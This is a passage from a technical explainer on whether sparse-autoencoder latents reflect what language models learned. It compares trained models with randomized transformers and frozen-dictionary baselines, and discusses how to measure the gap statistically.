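These checks cover the smaller models best. The final experiments took about 435 hours on a single high-end graphics processor, including 350 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Repeating that model's five versions with five seeds would take about 1,750 hours, so the seed check gives direct evidence about variation only in the smallest model, where the gap between trained and randomized versions was widest.

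Heap and colleagues also used a single explaining model. A stronger one might have recognized "Procter & Gamble", which would have raised the trained model's score. It might also have corrected the explanation that named the wrong token, so the effect on the gap is hard to predict.

### What the revised paper claims

The paper first appeared in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Its abstract stated that random and trained transformers produce similarly interpretable latents across model sizes and layers. In the revised version, published at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, Heap and colleagues emphasize the measurements instead. The new abstract reports that scores are similar "in many settings" and concludes that a high average score does not guarantee that an autoencoder has recovered features the model learned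 and uses.

The revised claim is better supported because it requires only that the scores be similar. The earlier claim, that the two sets of latents are equally interpretable, also requires the score to measure interpretability well, but the examples show that a wrong explanation can score highly and that an explanation can miss a clear theme. The new title is still more absolute than the text, since the scores differ somewhat between the trained and random versions of the smallest model, and the published figures for the largest model favour the random weights.

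Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that autoencoders capture information in a trained transformer that a random one lacks. They report one such difference, finding that a measure of how many different tokens activate a latent distinguishes trained from random models when the average scores do not. They recommend continuing to use the standard measures, but with a randomized model as a routine baseline and with additional measures of how abstract the latents are.

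The experiments also do not establish that every trained transformer would resemble its random versions this closely, since they used only Pythia models and text from RedPajama. Heap and colleagues suggest that the result may depend on the kind of data, because in chess models, autoencoders did much better on trained networks than on random ones.

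## Why features from untrained transformers score well

A transformer with random weights has learned nothing about language, but its embedding matrix still gives each token a fixed vector, which enters the network every time the token occurs. An autoencoder can therefore devote a latent to a single token, such as "vegetables". The explanation "fires on the word 'vegetables'" is easy to write and makes the latent's activations easy to predict. This is the leading account of why latents from untrained transformers score so well.

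### How a threshold isolates one token

Two random embeddings are nearly perpendicular, for the same reason that a random direction is rarely close to any single unit's axis. In the 4,096 dimensions of Pythia-6.9B's residual stream, their cosine similarity is typically about 1/√4,096 = 1/64 ≈ 0.016 in magnitude. A few of the roughly 50,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary will be closer to a given token by chance, but the largest of 50,000 normally distributed values is usually only about 4.2 standard deviations above the mean, so even the closest other embedding has a cosine similarity of about 4.2/64 ≈ 0.07.

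Suppose every embedding has length one, and a latent's encoder vector is the embedding of "vegetables", with a bias of −0.5. The latent computes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for "vegetables" and 0.07 − 0.5 = −0.43 for the closest other token. A ReLU turns negative values into zero, so the latent fires on one token out of 50,000. The same bias also singles out one token in Pythia-70M, where the residual stream has only 512 dimensions and the closest other embedding has a cosine similarity of about 0.19.

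Later layers add more vectors to the residual stream, but the current token can remain identifiable. Attention mixes in information from other positions within a layer. If a random attention layer averages the vectors of 25 unrelated tokens, the average is only about 1/√25 = 0.2 times as long as the current token's own vector, before the layer's weights rescale it. In the noise control, a token gets a new vector at every occurrence, so latents have no fixed direction to detect and score near chance.

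The latents that Heap and colleagues published from randomized versions of Pythia-6.9B fit this account. For nine of them, the paper shows the three passages that activate the latent most strongly. Each latent fires on the same token in all three, though the passages have no meaning in common. One fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Another fires on "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov".

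### Good scores for right and wrong explanations

In the version with redrawn weights and embeddings, a latent in layer 24 fires on "vegetables". Its explanation names the word and says it often relates to food, health and nutrition. The fuzzing score is 0.960. A high score is expected because the scoring model only has to check whether the marked token is "vegetables".

A latent in layer 16 fires on "cou", as in the English "couple" and the French "parcourez". Its explanation is "Polite expressions of gratitude, commonly used in informal written communication." None of the five example passages contains an expression of gratitude, but the explanation scores 0.946. The latent may also fire more weakly on words of thanks, and the passages given to the explaining and scoring models may have included such words.

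That guess is plausible because most latents in these autoencoders can't respond to only one token. The autoencoders keep the 32 largest latents at each position. If all 32 are active, and each of 50,000 tokens has its own set, the 262,144 latents of the largest autoencoder must respond to at least 50,000 × 32/262,144 ≈ 6 different tokens on average. One token can still dominate a latent's strongest activations, the ones researchers look at. Some explanations list unrelated words. One latent in layer 12 has an explanation about "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog", and scores 0.915.

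The same calculation gives about 49 tokens per latent in Pythia-70M, which has far fewer latents. Having more tokens per latent might contribute to the lower scores of small random models. It is unlikely to be the main reason, because scores for Pythia-160M stayed stable when the number of latents changed eightfold.

A latent may also depend on context even when a token-level explanation of it scores well. In an example from EleutherAI, the research group behind the fuzzing score, the explanation "fires on 'stop'" can score well in simulation even if the latent fires on the word only in certain contexts.

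### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues suspected that random transformers produce only simple latents like these, and they looked for a measure that would show it. They used token entropy, which measures how widely a latent's activation is spread over different tokens. Take the passages that activate the latent most, add up its activation on each token t, and divide by the total to get a share p(t). The entropy is

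H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

If all the activation falls on one token, H = −1 × log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If it is spread equally over eight tokens, each share is 1/8 and H = −8 × (1/8) × log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. A latent with 90% of its activation on one token and 10% on another has H = 0.47 bits, so weak activity on a second token adds little entropy.

In trained models, entropy rises with depth. Heap and colleagues expected this because later layers should contain more abstract features that depend less on the current token. In randomized models, entropy tends to be lower and does not rise in the same way. In the noise control, entropy is high throughout.

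The 80 latents that the paper describes in most detail show the same pattern. Each number in the table is the average of the published values for eight latents. The entropies can be compared with one another, but they are evidently not in bits, since latents that fire on many different tokens have entropies of only about 0.5.

| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 | Fuzzing AUROC, layers 16–28 |
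|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Redrawn, excluding embeddings | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Redrawn, including embeddings | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| Step 0 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Noise control | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

In the early layers, the trained model's latents are about as token-specific as those of the random models. In the later layers, the trained latents have at least five times the average entropy of the random models' latents. This equals the noise control's average entropy, so entropy alone would not separate the trained model from noise. The trained latents score far better than the noise control, but the score alone would rank the trained model below the random models.

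In the randomized models, latents with higher entropy generally have lower scores. This trend is weaker in the trained model, which also has latents with both high entropy and high scores. Heap and colleagues found no such latents in any other version. For example, a trained latent in layer 16 that fires on numbers in European street addresses has an entropy of 0.414 and a fuzzing score of 0.957. Another, in layer 20, fires on parts of film stars' surnames and has an entropy of 0.639 and a score of 0.900. None of the 48 latents from randomized models in the detailed examples has an entropy above 0.37.

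Heap and colleagues do not claim that entropy measures abstractness directly. The noise control has high entropy but no theme. A latent can also have low entropy and still depend on context. For example, one trained latent in layer 8 appears to fire on line breaks, and all five of its example passages are from fiction. Its entropy is only 0.097 because a line break is a single token, but recognizing fiction requires much more than that token.

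Single-token latents are common in trained models too. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* (2026) analyses 3.5 million latents from five models and finds that those that fire on a single vocabulary item and its variants are concentrated in layer 0. *Tokenized SAEs* suggests that autoencoders learn so many of them because single tokens and pairs of tokens recur in text much more often than any particular long-range context, so representing them reduces the training loss most. It proposes giving the autoencoder a table with one vector for each token, so that latents no longer have to encode which token is present. On GPT-2 small, autoencoders with this table generally reached the same loss about eight times faster.

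### The reply from 2025

When the paper by Heap and colleagues appeared, a reader on the forum LessWrong asked in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* how seriously to take it. The title refers to a study in which standard brain-scan analysis seemed to find activity in a dead salmon. The most detailed reply argued that the paper gave no new reason to doubt sparse autoencoders. The 2023 experiment with shuffled weights had already found many single-token latents. These are the easiest to explain automatically, and the commenter noted that all three of the random model's latents in the paper's appendix were single-token latents.

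Even a random transformer can carry some information about a token's position. Attention in these models can reach only the current and earlier tokens, so a token near the start is mixed with fewer others. In the version with redrawn embeddings, a layer 0 latent fires on "provider", and four of its five example passages start at the beginning of a document. The commenter's other claim, that autoencoders find latents that track position in real models but would not find them in a random transformer, may therefore be too strong.

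The reply concedes that the paper is a valid contribution to the field and that sparse autoencoders have flaws. It calls the work novel for using controls and covering many layers of a larger model. Another participant reported that several interpretability researchers considered the results valid but thought the scoring procedure partly explained them.

The token entropy results, already in the first version of the paper, support the commenter's main point. The new experiment was still worth doing because the 2023 control used a one-layer transformer, so it could not show that entropy rises with depth in trained models and stays low in random ones.

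### Sparse features in the input

The single-token account explains what the latents respond to. A more general question is why a few active latents can reconstruct a random network's activations. Heap and colleagues consider two hypotheses. The input may already be in superposition, and random layers may preserve that structure, or the random layers may strengthen or even create it.

Superposition can be written as

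x = Dz + ε

Here z is a long list of features, most of them zero, D has one column for each feature's direction, and ε is a small amount of normally distributed noise. The vector x has fewer dimensions than z has features. Now multiply by any matrix W, such as a layer's random weights:

Wx = WDz + Wε

Wx has the same form as x. The features z are unchanged, but their directions become the columns of WD, and the noise covariance changes from Σ to WΣWᵀ. For example, suppose a feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the value 5, so x = (3, 4). If W turns (a, b) into (2b, a + b), the feature's new direction is (1.6, 1.4) and Wx = (8, 7), which is 5 times that direction.

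An autoencoder can still find the features as long as W keeps their directions distinct. A large square matrix of independent random numbers roughly preserves the angle between any two given vectors, whereas a matrix that turned every vector into a multiple of (1, 0) would make the features indistinguishable.

A transformer's token embeddings fit this description. Let z have one entry per vocabulary item, with a 1 for the current token and zeros elsewhere, and let D be the embedding matrix. Pythia-6.9B then has about 50,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, with exactly one active at a time. So the single-token account is a special case of the first hypothesis.

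The derivation doesn't cover nonlinearities, but a ReLU need not destroy the structure either. If a ReLU network has no bias terms, doubling its input doubles its output. When only one feature is active, the inputs lie on a ray from the origin, and the outputs do too. When two features are active together, the output is generally not the sum of the two separate outputs, so the argument works best for very sparse inputs.

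### The toy data and the word vectors

Heap and colleagues first illustrated the idea with 10,000 points, each a mixture of three features in two dimensions. They drew the feature values from a distribution of mostly small numbers and occasional very large ones, so the points formed arms along the feature directions. After the points passed through a random two-layer network with a ReLU, the arms were still visible and had fewer points between them. This suggests that random layers may both preserve and sharpen the structure.

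A larger experiment followed these steps:

1. Generate 10,000 points in 256 dimensions from 512 known features, about five of them active at a time.
2. Generate a control with the same mean and variance but normally distributed values, and so without sparse features.
3. Pass both datasets through a random two-layer network.
4. Train autoencoders on the inputs and on the outputs, with a range of penalties on latent activity, and compare how sparse the latents are at each level of explained variance.

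On the original inputs, autoencoders with enough latents and a suitable penalty recovered the 512 directions almost perfectly. The outputs have no known feature directions to compare with, so sparsity at a given level of explained variance served as a proxy for superposition.

By this measure, the inputs with sparse features did much better than the normally distributed ones, but only slightly better once both had passed through the random network. Heap and colleagues conclude that the outputs of such networks are fairly sparse whatever the input. This supports the second hypothesis, because even inputs without sparse features seemed to have them afterwards. However, the proxy can't show that the features are real, because many kinds of regularity make data easier to reconstruct.

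A second version of the test used GloVe vectors, which represent words based on which other words appear near them in a large collection of text. The 300-dimensional GloVe vectors were easier to reconstruct sparsely than their normally distributed control, but by a smaller margin than the toy data. Passing either the GloVe vectors or the control through a random network again made them easier to reconstruct sparsely. This experiment used only one random seed, so small differences between the curves may not be reliable.

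The GloVe test also leaves out token repetition, which matters for the single-token account. Each word vector appears once in the GloVe dataset, but tokens recur in running text. In 100 million training tokens with a vocabulary of about 50,000, each token appears about 2,000 times on average. An autoencoder can learn a latent for a frequently repeated vector even if the vectors have no sparse structure among themselves. The embeddings at step 0 are random vectors that repeat in this way, and their latents still score well. The modest GloVe advantage is therefore little evidence against the single-token account.

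Heap and colleagues found some support for both hypotheses but left open which matters more in transformers. The noise control is relevant because its inputs have no recurring vectors. Its reconstruction errors tended to grow from layer to layer, whereas errors in the other versions fell. The layers did not make the noise easy to reconstruct, which is a reason to doubt that they create much sparse structure. However, the noise control has trained weights. Feeding new noise at every position into a transformer with random weights would test the second hypothesis more directly, but Heap and colleagues did not include this among their five versions.

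### A failed method or a simple network

In the first version of their paper, Heap and colleagues argued that a technique for understanding what a model learned to compute should distinguish trained models from untrained ones. Sparse autoencoders did not always do so, and the group suggested that these autoencoders therefore offer limited insight into what a model learned. Korznikov and colleagues go further and conclude that sparse autoencoders do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms.

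The opposing view is that the autoencoder describes the random network accurately. Token identity is one of the few things that a random transformer represents in an easily recoverable form, so a latent that fires on "vegetables" reflects something present in the network's activations. On this view, the flaw is in the score, which rates that latent as highly as a feature the model had to learn. A participant in the LessWrong thread predicted that latents from random networks would be much worse in quality than those from real language models.

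The entropy results favour this second view, since autoencoders trained on the two kinds of network produce different latents. But the results don't fully vindicate the autoencoders. The largest autoencoder had about five latents for every token in the vocabulary, yet some of its latents still seem to combine unrelated tokens such as "core", "meals" and "fog". If the random network's features are its tokens, those latents decompose even a simple network poorly.

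A correct description of the activations may also reflect the text more than the model. StefanHex raised this concern about trained models in *StefanHex's Shortform*. An autoencoder that compresses 512 dimensions into about 100 active latents might only be exploiting clusters in the data, so its success does not confirm that the activations are built from sparse features. He tested this with K-means, which describes each activation by a single cluster, and found that it explained 72% to 87% of the variance. Clusters of this kind could come from repeated tokens, whether or not the model was trained. Such latents can still be used to describe activations, but a researcher who wants to describe what a model learned has to show that they depend on its training.

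## Fixing a sparse autoencoder's directions at random values

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomized part of the autoencoder, to test whether high scores depend on what the autoencoder learned. Randomizing the transformer instead tests whether latents depend on what the language model learned.

### Three ways to freeze a dictionary

| Baseline | What stays random | What training can still change |
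|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | The decoder vectors | The encoder vectors and the thresholds for firing |
| Frozen encoder | The encoder vectors | The decoder vectors and the thresholds for firing |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Most of each decoder vector, which must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start | The encoder vectors, the thresholds, and the decoder vectors within that limit |

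If a training step moves one of the soft-frozen decoder's vectors past the limit, the researchers move it back to the boundary.

In the main experiment, the encoder and the decoder each have about 170 million weights, so freezing either one leaves half of the weights trainable.

The effect depends heavily on whether the encoder or the decoder is frozen. In the invented three-unit layer at the start, a latent with encoder vector (4, 3, 0) and bias −20 had the value 5 for the front of a car and 0 for the other pictures. Suppose its decoder vector is frozen at (0, 0.6, 0.8) instead of (0.8, 0.6, 0). The latent now adds (0, 3, 4) to the reconstruction instead of (4, 3, 0), so the reconstruction is poor. But it still fires only for the front of a car, and anyone who looked at its top examples would give it the same label.

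Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, makes the general point that claims about the direction of a latent's decoder vector are separate from claims about how its encoder behaves, though common evaluations conflate them. Freezing the decoder at random values removes only the claim about direction.

### The design of the experiment

Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on the residual stream of two open language models, Google's Gemma-2-2B (layers 12 and 19 of 26) and Meta's Llama-3-8B (layer 16 of 32). They used 500 million tokens of web text to train each autoencoder and gave it 32 latents per residual stream dimension, or 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. The main comparisons use autoencoders with about 160 active latents per token. Most of these are BatchTopK autoencoders, which keep the largest latent values across a whole batch of tokens,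 so some tokens can have more active latents than others.

The researchers compared the autoencoders on four measures:

- **Reconstruction:** explained variance.
- **Interpretability:** a form of detection score, averaged over 200 randomly chosen latents. GPT-4o-mini describes each latent from up to 15 of its top-activating passages, and a second copy judges 100 new passages, half of which activate the latent. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 0.5.
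- **Sparse probing:** for a concept such as a profession, a programming language or positive sentiment, the researchers pick the latent whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the concept. They then measure how accurately a simple classifier can detect the concept from that latent alone. Guessing again gives 0.5.
- **Causal editing:** the researchers take a sentence about Paris and replace some of the latents on the word "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but leaves other facts alone, such as the language people speak there. The score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

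Here are the results for BatchTopK autoencoders in layer 12 of Gemma. Except for interpretability, each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Interpretability | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.87–0.88 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
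| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | Shown in a chart | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | About 30% of latents above 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The abstract reports that the baselines "match" full training in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen decoder. The interpretability figure almost certainly comes from the soft-frozen decoder too, since the body of the paper reports 0.88 for that variant. No single baseline comes close to full training on every measure. The soft-frozen decoder trails by 0.06 in probing with one latent and by 0.13 with five, while the frozen decoder does much worse in reconstruction and editing.

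The results also depend on how the random vectors are drawn. The table uses the better of two options for each baseline: covariance-matched directions for the frozen decoder and uniformly random ones for the other two. With uniform directions, the frozen decoder's explained variance drops from 0.57 to 0.43. The frozen encoder does badly with covariance-matched directions, with an explained variance of only 0.11, probably because these cluster around the few directions where activations vary most, so many latents respond to nearly the same thing.

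### What an edit that does nothing would score

The causal editing results look strongest in the other two layers, where all the baselines score within about 0.05 of the fully trained autoencoders. In layer 16 of Llama, for example, the fully trained BatchTopK autoencoder scores 0.53 and the one with a frozen decoder scores 0.49.

But an edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5 on this measure, because it would never alter the targeted fact and would always preserve the others. One of the Llama baselines collapsed in training, with an explained variance of zero and a probing score equal to guessing, and still scored 0.485 on causal editing. In these layers even a fully trained autoencoder hardly beats a useless one, so a tie between it and a baseline is not informative.

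The remaining case is layer 12 of Gemma, where the fully trained autoencoder scores well above 0.5. The soft-frozen decoder matches it there, but the frozen decoder scores 0.55, about a quarter of the way from 0.5 to the trained score.

### How far random directions go by themselves

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the baselines do well because their dictionaries are so large that some random directions are bound to be useful. A rough calculation shows how much of the baselines' reconstruction performance this explains.

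In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the cosine similarity between an activation and a random direction has a standard deviation of 1/√2,304 = 1/48. Among 73,728 random directions, the best 160 are all more than about 2.85 standard deviations above zero and average about 3.15, which is a cosine of 0.066. Now add these 160 directions together. Their components along the activation sum to 160 × 0.066 ≈ 10.5. Their other components point in unrelated directions, so they partly cancel and have a combined length of only about √160 ≈ 12.6. The share of the activation that this sum can reconstruct, once rescaled, is

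10.5² / (10.5² + 12.6²) ≈ 0.41

A frozen decoder with uniformly random directions has a measured reconstruction score of 0.43, about what one would expect from choosing the nearest random directions for each activation, without any learned features. This supports the researchers' explanation for this baseline only. No comparable explanation accounts for the soft-frozen decoder's score of 0.79, although it also starts from uniformly random directions.

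Dictionary size is also a good explanation for the sparse probing results. The probe uses the best of 73,728 latents for each concept, so a dictionary can score well if only a few of its latents happen to match the concepts. The interpretability score is computed from randomly sampled latents, so it reflects the typical latent.

### What a vector can learn within the 0.8 limit

Korznikov and colleagues describe the soft-frozen decoder as nearly random. They calculate that the probability of any of the 73,728 decoder vectors being able to reach an arbitrary feature direction exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the baseline must get its scores by combining nearly fixed random directions, with only "vanishingly small adjustments".

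The probability is correct, but it concerns exact alignment. A vector at the limit can be written as

w = 0.8s + 0.6u

where s is its random starting direction and u is any direction perpendicular to s. Training is free to choose u, so every decoder vector can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a direction it had nothing to do with at the start. Chance similarities have a standard deviation of 1/48 ≈ 0.021, which makes 0.6 about 29 standard deviations above chance. In degrees, the vector can turn by 37, and 90 would make it perpendicular to its start.

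Several latents can also combine to approximate one direction. Suppose ten active latents have different starting directions and all learn the same u. Their sum has a component of 10 × 0.6 = 6 along u. The ten starting components are almost perpendicular, so their combined length is about 0.8 × √10 ≈ 2.5. The sum's cosine similarity with u is therefore 6/√(6² + 2.5²) ≈ 0.92. With 160 latents active at a time, an autoencoder can do this for several directions at once.

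The results suggest that letting the decoder vectors turn matters. With uniformly random starts, the explained variance is 0.43 for a fully frozen decoder, 0.79 for a soft-frozen one and 0.85 for a fully trained one. Allowing the vectors to turn by up to 37 degrees therefore closes about 84% of the gap between the frozen and fully trained decoders. The causal editing score also rises, from 0.56 to 0.73, but probing with one latent does not improve. We would expect this pattern if the gains come from what the decoder vectors learned, because reconstruction and editing use the decoder, while probing uses only the latents' activations.

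The researchers chose 0.8 after watching an ordinary autoencoder train. After 5% of its training, or 25 million tokens, it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most decoder vectors were still close to their starting directions. After 10%, the similarities were concentrated near 0.8. They call this a "lazy" regime, in which small adjustments account for most of the performance. It may be fairer to treat the soft-frozen decoder as one that stopped learning early. On that reading, its results show that the standard scores rise early in training and then barely reflect what the remaining 90% or so adds. This is a useful criticism of the scores, but it doesn't show that random directions suffice.

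Still, the limit matters if each latent is meant to represent one feature. A decoder vector can reach a cosine similarity of 0.8 to a given feature only if it starts with a similarity of at least 0.28, which is 13 standard deviations above chance. None of 73,728 random vectors will be that close. If features are particular directions, the soft-frozen decoder can't represent each one with its own latent, yet its scores barely drop.

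### The frozen encoder's uneven latents

The frozen encoder is the baseline closest to the random directions in the earlier comparisons. Each latent measures inputs along a random direction, and training sets only its firing threshold and the vector it adds to the reconstruction. It is also the baseline whose latents are clearly harder to interpret.

Only about 30% of the latents score above 0.7. Even if those all scored 1.0 and the rest scored 0.7, the average would be 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.79, below the fully trained average of 0.90. This agrees with the 2023 results on Pythia-70M, where SAE latents beat random directions even when the random directions were given a bias and a ReLU.

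But guessing would produce far fewer than 30%. Guessing on 100 passages gives a score with a standard error of 0.05, so only about one latent in 60,000 would score above 0.7 by chance. A random projection followed by a high threshold therefore yields some latents with an easily described theme, one of which responds to the names of sports teams. Clusters of similar passages could produce such latents the same way they produce coherent top examples for random directions. Korznikov and colleagues picked their printed examples from the best-scoring latents, so the examples don't show what a typical latent looks like.

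Comparing the frozen encoder with the soft-frozen decoder suggests that most of an autoencoder's interpretability comes from learning when latents should fire. A researcher who presents an interpretability score as evidence about the decoder's directions is measuring the encoder instead.

### A test with 3,200 known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each data point by adding about 20 of them in varying amounts. They trained four types of autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time to match the data. They counted a feature as recovered if some decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

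| Autoencoder type | Recovered when all features are equally common | Recovered when frequencies vary widely |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about 67% of the variance. This is clear evidence that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the features that generated them.

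When frequencies vary, an autoencoder can recover a small share of the features and still capture much of the activity. The features' frequencies range from about 1 in 16 data points to 1 in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most common 8% of features therefore account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the autoencoders recovered almost exclusively common features. By the same calculation, the 43% that TopK recovered could cover about 99% of occurrences. An explained variance of 71% is not very surprising if an autoencoder has found the features responsible for half of the activity.

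The artificial layer is also more crowded than Gemma's probably is. Random directions in 100 dimensions overlap with a typical cosine of 0.1, so 20 active features create interference of about 0.1 × √20 ≈ 0.45 along the direction of any absent feature. If each active feature has strength 1, about 40 absent features will appear to have a strength above 1. The same calculation for Gemma, with 160 of 73,728 features active in 2,304 dimensions, gives only five or six. The researchers matched the ratio of features to dimensions, but that does not make the task equally difficult.

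TopK's success shows that the task was still possible. TopK differs from BatchTopK only in keeping exactly 20 latents for every data point instead of 20 on average, and Korznikov and colleagues think this stricter rule leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. TopK also did best on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others.

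On Gemma's real activations, however, TopK autoencoders with frozen parts remained competitive with a fully trained one, as frozen BatchTopK autoencoders did. The researchers take this as a sign that TopK's success was an artifact of the simple artificial data. But TopK could equally be recovering more of Gemma's features without the scores reflecting it. The researchers can't distinguish these explanations because they never tested a frozen TopK autoencoder on data whose true features are known.

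### From a verdict on autoencoders to a verdict on scores

In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoders do not reliably decompose a model's mechanisms. They wrote in the abstract that autoencoders recover only 9% of true features and so fail at their core task. In a summary posted with that version, they described autoencoders as "barely better than random baselines".

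The revised abstract limits the claim of low recovery to three of the four architectures, acknowledging TopK as the exception. It concludes that current measures are not enough to certify that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. The experiments support this conclusion much better than the earlier one, because the soft-frozen decoder scores high even though it can't align its vectors with individual features. The revision also recommends training all three baselines alongside any new type of autoencoder and judging the gap on each measure separately, instead of giving an overall pass or fail.

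The researchers suspect that features go missing because the training objective rewards any sparse reconstruction, whether or not it uses the model's own features. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* supports this with a mathematical argument that the objective can favour merging two features into one latent or splitting one across several, even with unlimited data. But TopK also minimizes reconstruction error, so the objective can't fully explain the failures in the artificial data.

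### Comparing two training runs with two random dictionaries

If an autoencoder finds features that really exist in the model, a second autoencoder trained from a different random start should find them too. This test doesn't require a language model to write or judge explanations, and it has its own random baseline.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes the usual procedure for comparing two dictionaries. Researchers compute the cosine similarity between every decoder vector in one and every decoder vector in the other. They can then average each vector's similarity to its closest match, or pair the vectors one to one and count the pairs whose similarity is above 0.7.

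*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) used this kind of comparison and found that only 30% of features were shared between runs of an autoencoder with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. That is low for a method meant to discover the model's features, but far above chance. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a cosine similarity of 0.7 is 45 standard deviations above the mean for random vectors.

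The average similarity to the closest match is harder to interpret without a baseline, because even random vectors will have some similarity to their closest match in a large dictionary. With 73,728 random vectors in 2,304 dimensions, that similarity is about 0.09. It can be much higher in a layer with fewer dimensions. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu studied a small transformer with 128 dimensions, trained on arithmetic. After more than 1,000 passes through the data, the average similarity between runs levelled off at 0.73. This was 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries, which was therefore about 0.30 and could be mistaken for modest agreement without a baseline.

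Reconstruction had stopped improving by the 20th pass, when agreement between runs was still indistinguishable from chance. Liu found the same pattern in three Pythia models. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in some cases with limited training, reconstruction appears to have stopped improving while the similarity between decoders is still within 1.5% of the random baseline. Longer training raised this similarity, but agreement in when latents fire and how they affect the model lagged behind.

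Agreement between runs should distinguish frozen baselines from fully trained autoencoders better than the other scores do. Two frozen decoders with different random starts agree only by chance, however well they score on probing. If a latent in each of two soft-frozen decoders has learned the same direction u, the vectors share only their 0.6u components, so their similarity is about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, far below 0.7. Fully trained autoencoders have no such limit. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should routinely report agreement between runs alongside reconstruction.

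Even when agreement is low, the unmatched latents may reflect real structure. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in an independently trained autoencoder. Latents that reappeared carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The others mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare surface features of the text. In artificial data with known features, though, different runs could learn the same small subspace, such as a plane, but different directions within it. Matching latents one at a time would miss the shared subspace and count this as disagreement.

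## Measuring the gap between a model and its baseline

After scoring a model and its baseline, a researcher still has to decide what the difference between the scores means. In a hypothetical study, a researcher trains a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 of a language model, gets an average interpretability score of 0.90, and concludes that the model has learned concepts people can understand.

### Making the two cases comparable

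That conclusion is too vague to test. A testable version is that the latents are easier to explain because the language model was trained. The baseline for this claim is a language model with the same architecture and randomly redrawn weights, with a new autoencoder trained on its activations. A random dictionary would be the wrong baseline because it leaves the trained language model in place.

Everything else should stay the same. Both autoencoders should use layer 12, the same text, the same number of latents, and the same number of active latents per token. Korznikov and colleagues also kept the training settings and the order of the training data identical when they compared trained and partly frozen autoencoders.

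The latents of the trained and random networks' autoencoders may differ in how often they fire, and this alone can create a gap in average scores. Suppose that in both networks, rare latents score 0.95 on average and common ones 0.80. If 70% of the trained network's latents are rare, its average is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.905. If only 40% of the random network's latents are rare, its average is 0.86. The gap of 0.045 comes entirely from the mix of rare and common latents. To remove it, the researcher can group the latents by how often they fire and sample equally from each group. Reporting the unmatched gap is also useful, since training may have made the latents rarer.

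The researcher should choose latents at random rather than pick the best examples. Korznikov and colleagues scored 200 random latents from each autoencoder, leaving out "dead" ones that fired on fewer than one in a million inputs. At most 1% of latents were dead in the autoencoders for which they give a figure, so excluding them hardly mattered. But if half of a baseline's latents were dead, its average score would describe only the other half, so the researcher should also report the share of dead latents. Korznikov and colleagues also included weak activations in their test passages, which makes it harder for a label to score well if it describes only a latent's strongest examples.

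Finally, scoring should be blind to which network each latent came from. The researcher can remove identifying labels, shuffle the latents from both autoencoders into one list, and use the same prompts for all. Settling the prompts before looking at any scores also helps, because prompts tuned on the trained network's latents would give that network an advantage.

### A significant gap can be small

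Suppose the random network's latents average 0.87, like the partly frozen baseline of Korznikov and colleagues, with 200 latents scored for each network. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.12 (an assumption), the standard error of the difference is

√(0.12²/200 + 0.12²/200) = 0.012

The difference of 0.03 is 2.5 standard errors. If the two networks' latents had the same true average, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 1% of the time, so the result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

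The size of the gap is a separate matter. The score is the share of correct yes-or-no answers, so guessing gives 0.5. The baseline therefore reproduces

(0.87 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 92.5%

of the trained network's score above chance. Collecting more data makes the gap more significant without making it any larger:

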